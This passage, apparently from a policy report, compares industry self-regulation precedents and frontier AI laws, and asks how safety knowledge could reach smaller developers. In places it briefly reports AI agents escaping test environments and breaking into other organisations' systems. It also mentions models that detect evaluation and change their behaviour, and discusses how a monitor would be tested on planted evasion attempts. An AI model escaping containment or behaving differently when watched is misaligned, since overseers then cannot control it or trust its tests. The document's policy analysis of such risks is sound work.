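If OpenAI publishes a filter for dangerous messages and says nothing about what competitors should do, there is no agreement for Section 1 to prohibit. Cohere can adopt the filter, change it or ignore it. Competitors don't break the law even if every one of them independently adopts it because it works, since companies may copy one another's sensible decisions. OpenAI can also slow its own research without anyone's permission, as it did when it paused training in September.

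The legal position changes when companies agree to follow the same rule. Each gives up some freedom to offer a different product or release it sooner, and a court may ask what customers lose as a result. If the companies also refuse to deal with developers who reject the rule, a smaller developer may have a strong claim that they have shut it out. Agreeing to delay more capable models is legally riskier still, even when the companies have good reasons for it.

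Publishing alone still carries some legal risk. A company with monopoly power could break the law by publishing false claims about the danger of a rival's product. A public offer to slow down if competitors do the same may also look like an invitation to collude, which the FTC can challenge even if nobody accepts. OpenAI's 30 November call for shared thresholds is more like such an invitation than the Teen Safety Policy Pack is, because it depends on what other developers agree to do. A company can publish its own thresholds and the evidence for them without asking other developers to commit to anything, and smaller developers could still use both.

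## Voluntary industry standards and what makes them hold

When one developer publishes its thresholds and the evidence for them, other companies can ignore both. Under a voluntary standard, several companies agree to follow the same rule without a legal requirement, and ideally someone notices when one of them breaks it. Software makers, chemical companies and nuclear operators have all tried this, and getting companies to follow a standard proved harder than agreeing on its text.

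### From one company's practice to a shared standard

In 2026, many developers needed a better way to keep AI agents inside a test environment. One company's method could become the industry standard in five steps, each of which can fail.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The company describes its method | The description is too vague to copy |
| Comparison | Someone measures several companies' methods against one another | The companies count different things |
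| Common text | Companies agree on wording | The wording is empty, or fits only its authors' methods |
| Checking | Someone finds out who follows the text | The checker sees only documents, or needs the company's money |
| Consequences | A company that breaks the rule loses something | It gains more from the breach than it loses |

Software can spread a practice faster than a written description can. *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a set of agent safety tools in September. One of them, OpenShell, is an open-source program that runs outside the model and limits what an agent can do, so a small firm can install it without working out how to build such a barrier. A companion tool, Sentry, stops agents that cross the barrier, but it runs on Nvidia's processors.

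Comparison requires shared definitions. If one company counts an escape whenever an agent leaves its test environment, and another only when the agent enters someone else's system, the second will report fewer escapes even if its tests are just as leaky. The same problem affects access to AI tools for finding security flaws. Each provider has its own criteria for whom to trust with them and when to withdraw access, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

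A text tends to become vaguer as more companies have to sign it. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace to executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). No company could break this rule, because how much responsibility each party bears hasn't been decided.

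OpenAI issued its first guidelines for training frontier models in September, and they are closer to practice. Gibson lists some of their headings, including approvals, audits, the ability to reverse a change, and "pre-mortems", in which staff argue in advance about how a training run could go wrong. For another company to comply with a rule on approvals, the rule would also have to specify who must approve a run and whether a single engineer can stop it.

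Checking can range from reading a company's own declaration to trying to break its safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it expects this to produce evidence that other companies can reuse. The company with the homework-help app could then rely on an assessment of the original model and pay only to have its own changes assessed.

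The consequences of a breach matter most when following the rule is expensive. A company that considers only its own interest will follow a rule if *pL* > *S*, where *S* is what it saves by breaking the rule, *p* is the probability that someone finds out, and *L* is what it then loses. If skipping a test saves $2 million and checks catch one skipped test in four, *L* has to exceed $8 million. If the test would delay a leading developer's new model by three weeks, at a cost of $500 million, *L* has to exceed $2 billion. No trade association could collect such a fine, so the loss would have to come from customers, insurers or a government. But a 20-person firm might go out of business if it lost a certificate its customers demanded.

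### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

In 2001, the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through computers that ran Microsoft's server software. The following January, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security before new features, and the company stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and search the code for flaws. By 2004, Microsoft had turned what it learned into the Security Development Lifecycle, a series of tasks that most of its product teams had to complete. Teams listed the ways someone could attack a design before building it, then used tools to find dangerous code, and finally had to pass a security review that could delay the release.

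Two of its designers, Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, published early results. Microsoft issued 62 bulletins about critical or important flaws for Windows 2000 in its first year. It issued 24, 61 per cent fewer, for Windows Server 2003, which went through an early form of the process. This was Microsoft's own comparison of two products, and other differences between them may have contributed to the drop. But the bulletins were public, so a sceptical customer could count them.

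Microsoft published its detailed guidance in 2008, along with a free tool for analysing attacks on a design. In 2010, it added a shorter version for companies with few resources and changed the licence so that others could adapt the material. By then, Microsoft and four other technology companies had founded SAFECode, an industry group that published a guide based on its members' practices.

In February 2022, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework. The framework cites both Microsoft's process and SAFECode's guide as references for its recommendations. It mostly describes results, such as protecting code from unauthorised changes, and lets each developer choose how to achieve them, so a small firm can use it without copying how Microsoft is organised. In 2024, NIST added recommendations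 for developers of generative AI.

In September 2022, seven months after version 1.1 appeared, the White House told federal agencies to buy software only from suppliers that declared they followed practices from the framework. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to comply, although most could vouch for their own compliance. In January 2026, the White House withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide whether to ask for the declarations.

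The case is encouraging for a leading developer deciding whether to publish. Microsoft gave up little, because competitors could learn to write safer code without learning how to build Windows. Similarly, an AI developer would give up little by publishing a content policy or a method for isolating agents. But 14 years passed between Microsoft's detailed guidance and version 1.1 of the framework, and an AI guideline that took that long would describe models no longer in use.

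### Responsible Care without sanctions

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies lost public trust. Canadian producers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it and made participation a condition of membership.

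Members promised to follow ten principles and detailed codes on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, which did not publish individual results. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside checks of the reports and expelled no company for failing to comply.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law required plants to file with the government. Their data covered about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, and they gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. Because releases depend on a plant's size and industry, they compared each plant's releases with an estimate for a typical plant of the same size and industry. They then combined the results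 for each company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

The study found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, and members actually improved more slowly than non-members. This does not prove that the programme slowed them down, because companies chose whether to join and may have differed in ways the data did not capture. But it is strong evidence against the idea that peer pressure and a shared text would be enough to speed up improvement.

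A programme without sanctions can also attract companies with poor records. If nobody checks, a heavy polluter has more reason to join than a clean company, because it gets the same good reputation and needs it more. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that heavier polluters were more likely to join unless the programme had explicit sanctions.

Later research was more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that plants whose owners took part released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. In another study that year, they estimated that participation made accidents about 69 per cent less likely. Companies may have taken the codes seriously on accidents because they already had a reason to prevent them. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas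 neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

If AI companies behave in the same way, they will follow shared rules about failures that annoy customers or damage their own systems, but neglect rules about dangers that fall mostly on strangers. The American chemical association eventually decided promises were not enough and began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

### Peer review in nuclear power

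The most successful of the three precedents also began with an accident. On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the emergency supply of water, and part of the reactor core melted.

Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send operators clearer instructions. The company had still not sent them when the accident at Three Mile Island happened. The accident shows what can happen when the company that first learns of a danger does not pass on a one-page warning.

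The American nuclear power industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company that ran a nuclear plant in the country joined. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators spends about two weeks at each plant. They watch the work, compare it with INPO's standards and rate the plant. INPO also collects reports of mishaps, works out which ones matter to other plants and tells their operators what to change. The team checks at the next review whether the operators made those changes.

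The reviewers take ideas back to their own companies, which would be particularly useful to a small AI developer. An engineer from Cohere who spent two weeks reviewing how Google isolates its agents would probably learn more than she could from any published framework.

INPO does not publish its ratings, but it has several ways to put pressure on companies that receive poor ones. The sociologist Joseph Rees describes them in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO's president presented the ratings to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to face his peers. The operators' mutual insurer required INPO membership for cover and considered the ratings when it set premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, reinforced both pressures because it could shut a plant down.

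At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer review had little effect until the regulator acted. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own standards body, had criticised the plant's management for years. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's plans for improvement were inadequate, and its top executives left within months.

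Safety improved greatly in those years. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, but only about one a year by the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Commission tightened its rules at the same time. The reviews also don't catch everything. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, which both INPO's reviewers and the Commission's inspectors had missed.

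### Which of these conditions AI shares

| Condition | Secure software | Responsible Care at first | Nuclear power | Leading AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure results | Yes, from published flaws | Yes, from reported emissions | Partly, from shutdowns and official inspections | Only for some risks |
| Someone checks each company | Rarely | No | Yes, regularly | Sometimes, usually by invitation |
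| A breach is costly | For some government suppliers | No | Yes | Mostly to reputation |
| One company's accident hurts the others | A little | Yes | Yes | Increasingly |
| Sharing helps a direct competitor | A little | Somewhat | Hardly | Yes, for some knowledge |

AI companies are becoming hostages of each other in Rees's sense. After OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems, the Federal Trade Commission investigated Anthropic and other companies as well as OpenAI, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Nuclear reactor owners, however, are also tied together financially. If an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, American law makes the owners of all the others contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Cohere and Google owe nothing when OpenAI's agents break into a company, so they have less reason to pay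 for inspections of OpenAI.

Competition is the other large difference. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so an operator in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling and warned against giving the job to the industry's lobbying association. But it noted that oil companies compete and guard their technology in a way that nuclear operators do not. AI companies are more like oil companies in this respect, at least where a safety method would also speed up a rival.

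AI has no counterpart to the emissions reports that King and Lenox used. Repeating their study would require knowing how often each company's agents escaped and how many tests it ran, but companies disclose such figures selectively. A public record of incidents with common definitions would be worth having even without a standard, because outsiders could use it to test whether any later standard worked.

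### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders' joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, said the group would benefit "the entire AI ecosystem", in part through a public library of solutions. The Forum has since published reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge and describing a company's safeguards. A company like Mistral can use these reports without permission, but they are too technical for a firm that only adds a chat service to its website.

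Members of the Frontier Model Forum keep some of the most useful information to themselves. In March 2025, the Forum announced that they had signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The agreement does not entitle a smaller developer to a warning if its model has the same weakness.

Membership is open to companies that develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint projects, as Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* explained at the time. The founders defined frontier models as ones that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition would exclude almost every company except the one that released the newest such model. Even read generously, it excludes the homework-help company and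 probably Cohere.

The Frontier Model Forum has also helped outsiders by funding research. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million, from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists, for research on testing frontier models. Start-ups can receive these grants, but a small developer whose product has a weakness today needs to be warned about it more than it needs research funding.

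INPO's members varied widely in size, and excluding the smallest would have made no sense because an accident at one of their plants would have hurt everyone. The Forum could likewise offer smaller developers a second kind of membership and warn them of a problem once a fix exists.

### The Partnership on AI's guidance

*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) covers more of the industry. It was published by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. The guidance sorts models by capability and method of release, and recommends more precautions for more capable and more widely available models. An expanded version also addresses companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them. It is one of the few shared texts that describe a role a five-person firm could have.

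For each subject, the guidance separates "baseline" practices from "recommended" ones. A company that offers restricted access to a frontier model should, as a baseline, start training on a small scale, test repeatedly for risks, and bring in outside experts to attack the model. It should also state in advance when it would not release a model.

Most of the practices that would help competitors are recommended, not baseline, including sharing security lessons across the industry and publishing how the company manages risk internally. Disclosing the results of outside attacks on the model is a baseline practice, but the company has to do so "responsibly", which leaves it much discretion. A company could therefore meet nearly the whole baseline while teaching smaller developers very little.

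Partnership on AI acknowledges in its guidance that some of this is unsettled. It describes step-by-step release, for example, as a less explored safeguard. The guidance is a good list of questions for a company that wants to improve, but like Responsible Care in its first decade, it relies on each company to assess itself. A bank that wants to know whether a supplier follows the guidance has to find out on its own.

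### The body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times quotes him as saying it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire good people and pay for computing power. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took up the idea.

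FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members' fees, but it isn't voluntary in the usual sense because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. It tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that it could not do so before the Commission had reviewed the decision.

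Without legal backing, an AI standards body could copy FINRA's rules but would not have FINRA's power to enforce them. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, whereas a company that left the AI body could keep selling its models. The Securities and Exchange Commission also protects small brokers, who can object to a proposed FINRA rule before the Commission approves it. A small AI developer that objected to a rule could appeal only to the body itself or to a court.

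*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the three companies first planned a body under federal oversight. They dropped this plan when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then planned a new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

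As of early December 2026, there seems to be no announced launch and no published charter showing who votes. Hassabis stepped down in August from running Google's AI work. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and has said he will spend more time on policy, according to The National.

No one has announced a seat for smaller developers either. FINRA also reserves board seats by firm size. Brokerages with no more than 150 registered staff elect three members, medium-sized firms elect one, and large firms elect three. Members from outside the industry outnumber those from within it. The AI body could reserve seats in the same way, but it would have to separate companies like Cohere, which train large models, from firms that build on other companies' models. Otherwise, Cohere would probably fill every small-company seat, and it might not care much about what a test costs a five-person firm.

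Some large companies may also stay out of the body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. If Meta stayed out, the members would have to decide whether to keep an expensive rule that a major competitor ignored. Every operator had joined INPO, so it never faced this problem.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, which a regulator under White House control could not provide. The collapse of the draft order shows how easily politics can interfere. But a body that gets most of its money from three companies would also need independence from those companies, including fees that members can't withhold when they dislike a finding and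 auditors whom the audited company does not choose.

### OpenAI's standards paper

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) proposed that leading developers agree on safety principles and share what they learn about new risks, and compared this to building codes. The comparison supports something stronger than a voluntary agreement, because private organisations write model building codes but governments adopt them as law, and inspectors can stop work that violates them.

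On 21 September 2026, OpenAI set out a more detailed plan in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The paper proposes a way to align national and international standards, common measurements, and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. It gives particular attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build their successors. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it unless people can keep meaningful control.

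The plan for incident reports would do the most for smaller developers. It includes common severity levels and reporting thresholds, so a small firm that can't read every report could start with the most serious ones. With shared definitions, it could also compare how often agents escape from different types of test environments.

OpenAI left open who would assign the levels, whether small firms would also have to report, and whether anyone outside governments would see the reports. It said the standards would not automatically lead to licences or compulsory reviews before release, so a country could adopt the measurements and do nothing with the results. But OpenAI did not regard voluntary standards as sufficient. Twelve days earlier, Lehane (2026) had announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

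### The White House accord

On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify this, submit to an independent outside auditor, and put a committee of its board in charge of the process.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". AI Central points out that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and includes no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It also argues that the signatories already had all four layers, so the accord required no change from them. AI Central is a critic, and a company can have a safety team that lacks the power to overrule the people who want to release a model. But if the accord did require a change at any of the six companies, outsiders can't tell from its text.

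In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) takes a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Someone must be able to see what a company does, and an independent body must be able to demand reasons and impose consequences. Under the accord, an auditor could see what the company does, but only the company's own board could demand reasons, and nobody outside the company could impose consequences. Rost rates voluntary commitments by leading AI companies as the weakest design among the six arrangements he studied. The ratings are his alone, and he acknowledges that other analysts might disagree on borderline cases.

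The accord does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether the findings will be public. It also makes no provision for companies that did not sign. A 20-person firm can monitor its model, but the engineer who built the model would also have to serve as the "internal verification team", and the board may consist of the founders. AI Central worries about the accord's statement that such measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". A law that copied the four layers word for word would fit the signatories better than other companies. But the text is so general that lawmakers would have to work out the details, and smaller companies could still ask for rules that suit them.

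Some advocates of light regulation liked the approach. In October, Londono welcomed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). This commitment seems to be either the accord or a companion to it. He thought it was in many ways a positive path towards self-regulation, but that it left important questions unanswered.

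Ten companies, including Cohere and Mistral, signed the Paris call in November and agreed to some independent testing, early warnings, and shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A smaller developer at least had the chance to sign, and it can insist on the promised warnings if the larger signatories withhold them.

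### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would require the most of companies. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing shared capability thresholds. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gave up human control. They called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. Anews reports that the thresholds would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, but could move as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

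Much depends on what "sufficient" means. Suppose the first threshold, reliable monitoring, required a monitor to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a model's attempts to evade control. A developer could test this by planting such attempts and counting how many the monitor catches. The monitor would have to catch about 3,000 in a row for the developer to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the standard (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The most useful thing OpenAI could publish alongside a threshold is therefore the test for passing it, since a smaller developer could run this test if a leading one supplied the planted attempts.

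Even a perfect score might mislead. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so a monitor that catches every planted attempt might still miss a real one. Someone other than the developer would have to judge whether the test was realistic enough, because the developer has an interest in passing the threshold.

OpenAI has not said who should judge instead. The planned standards body is an obvious candidate, but if its three founders are also the first to reach a threshold, they would be judging one another's models. A government institute would avoid this, though it would need staff and computing power on the scale Hassabis described. The companies would also need legal advice before agreeing to hold back models, even though the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has, according to Mondaq, offered to meet any laboratory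 with a concern.

The proposal also does not address what happens if a developer refuses to join or falls behind. If one company passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, the others would have to choose between waiting at a growing disadvantage and following it. Cohere or Mistral would need to know whether they could rely on a safeguard that a leading developer had already proved, or would have to prove it again. If every company had to repeat the whole demonstration at its own expense, a threshold that OpenAI passed in a few months might hold up a smaller developer for years, even with the same safeguard.

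## Government mandates and their treatment of smaller developers

A developer can decline OpenAI's shared thresholds but not a mandate, which is a safety requirement that a law imposes and a public authority enforces. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted mandates for developers of the most capable models, and each turns part of the supposed duty to publish into a legal obligation. Only the European law also requires a leading developer to give other companies information for their own use.

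### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of text fragments in its training data, then by six. If the company with the homework-help app trained a model of 20 billion parameters on a billion fragments of school lessons, it would use about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a millionth of the threshold.

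Any company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law also applies to developers elsewhere if Californians can use their models, so being based in Paris would not exempt Mistral. Cohere's revenue at the end of 2025 was less than half the revenue threshold, so it would have had only the lighter duties in 2026 even if it had trained a frontier model.

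A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, and explain how the company takes official standards and industry best practices into account. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

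Even smaller frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also include a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outsiders took part in them.

These assessments concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A company could therefore comply without publishing anything about eating disorders, discrimination or teenagers, which a small firm with a chat service has to deal with far more often.

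The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Trade secret redactions probably keep the most useful material from smaller developers.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. OpenAI took in $1 million about every 40 minutes in 2025, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. Bad publicity or an angry customer might deter it more. Wilson Sonsini points out that employees can also sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

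Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office will publish an annual summary, without company names, that smaller developers could learn from.

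However, the summary may leave out a lot. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. Nobody was physically harmed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A similar breach would therefore probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An engineer at a small firm would want to read about many escapes that don't meet these criteria.

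Companies may also write one document for the regulator and another for themselves. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies can game such requirements. The reason may be innocent, since a company may want to promise more in its own policy than it is willing to make legally enforceable. But a smaller developer that wanted to learn from Anthropic would have to read the voluntary policy as well.

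### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It has no revenue threshold, so Mistral and Google have the same basic duties. Each must publish a summary of its training content, adopt a copyright policy and keep technical records for the authorities. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test for and reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

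CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research institute, observes that disagreements about definitions and scope may seem small but have often blocked legislation. The choice between computing power and revenue as a threshold matters because a rich company can train a modest model, while a company with little revenue can train a very powerful one with investors' money. California exempts the low-revenue company from most of its requirements, but Europe does not.

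Article 53 of the Act comes closest to a legal duty to help smaller developers. A company that provides a general-purpose model must give businesses that build it into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. A five-person firm that rents Mistral's model is entitled to this information, but the duty covers only customers and doesn't extend to tests that the firm could run itself. Developers of free, open-weight models don't have to supply the information unless the model poses systemic risk, so the homework-help company might get only what the original developer chose to post online.

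Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the homework-help company's model had originally learned from 10 trillion fragments of text, training it on a billion fragments of school lessons would add about one ten-thousandth to the computing power used. The company would stay outside these rules, although an app that graded students could come under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems once those apply.

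In July 2025, independent experts finished a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. More than two dozen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must find another way to show that it complies.

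The chapter on safety and security mainly covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory sends its full safety framework, and a report on each model, to the Commission's AI Office. It has to publish summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information. The regulator can therefore learn much more than a competitor. Withholding information from competitors makes sense for details of an unfixed weakness, but less sense for a test that would work on any developer's model.

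The code encourages cooperation, but only weakly. Signatories recognise the advantages of sharing test methods and infrastructure, and the importance of involving companies that adapt or build on their models. These statements are in the introductory principles, so a signatory that shared nothing would probably not break a commitment.

The code also allows simpler ways to comply for small and medium-sized enterprises and for slightly larger "small mid-caps", and these companies can ask the AI Office for help. The Commission recommends limiting the small mid-cap category to companies with fewer than 750 employees, and Cohere has more than 800. A company can therefore be too large to get this help in Europe even if it is small enough to be exempt from most of California's duties.

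A signatory can do less testing if it shows that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. Smaller developers would benefit most from this rule, but using it requires detailed knowledge of the other model's design, abilities and safeguards. A leading developer has that knowledge of its own earlier models, while Cohere rarely has it of OpenAI's, so more detailed publication by OpenAI could directly reduce Cohere's costs.

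Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $400 million, which is 400 times California's maximum for a single violation. For a small provider, €15 million could exceed its entire revenue, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate. Four months is too short to judge how strictly it will use these powers.

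### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely resembles California's law, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office for frontier AI in its financial regulator.

Illinois goes further on verification. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the law's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's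 competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report. The developer must also let employees report dangers anonymously and give them monthly updates.

Akerman, another law firm, compares this to securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. It argues that the California and New York laws provided no clear way to verify that a company follows its own framework. An audit helps with that, but confirming that a company follows a poor framework doesn't make anyone safer. California's legislators have also addressed auditors' conduct in AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors with the state.

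| Law | Companies covered | What they publish | Independent checks | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework; report on each new model | No audit, but companies disclose any outside evaluation | Only the short model report if revenue is $500 million or less |
| EU AI Act and code | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training content; under the code, some safety summaries | Outside testing under the code, with exceptions | No general exemption; simpler compliance for some |
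| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | No audit | Similar revenue threshold |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus a report on the audit | Yearly audit from 2028 | No audit if revenue is $500 million or less |

### What the thresholds leave undone

The American revenue threshold largely addresses the objection that safety rules entrench established companies, because it exempts smaller firms from audits that could bankrupt them. Kevin Frazier notes in Lawfare that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should reduce the burden on small companies that are not at the frontier.

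But an exemption gives a company no safety guidance. The 20-person company saves the cost of an audit but still doesn't know how to test its filter on messages from real teenagers. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature wrote that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. By then, such a company may have grown for years without adopting any of the practices the law requires of large ones.

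Requiring large companies to publish their frameworks does not fill the gap by itself either, because a published framework may be as vague about safeguards as Amazon's. A small firm would need the test itself, the score that counts as a failure, and an account of what the engineers changed afterwards. Lawmakers could require companies to publish more of this, for instance by making them release a test once they have stopped relying on it. They would have to exempt tests that help attackers, and companies might respond to the requirement by developing fewer tests worth publishing.

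Requiring a different document might also help smaller developers. In October 2025, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, proposed that developers of widely used language models publish a model specification, which describes how they intend their models to behave. Developers would also have to explain how they change their models for children and how they identify children on their platforms. The company with the homework-help app could learn more from those explanations than from any assessment of biological weapons. Ball would choose the companies by their number of users, which is a better guide than revenue to which companies have encountered ordinary users' problems.

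### Governments as publishers

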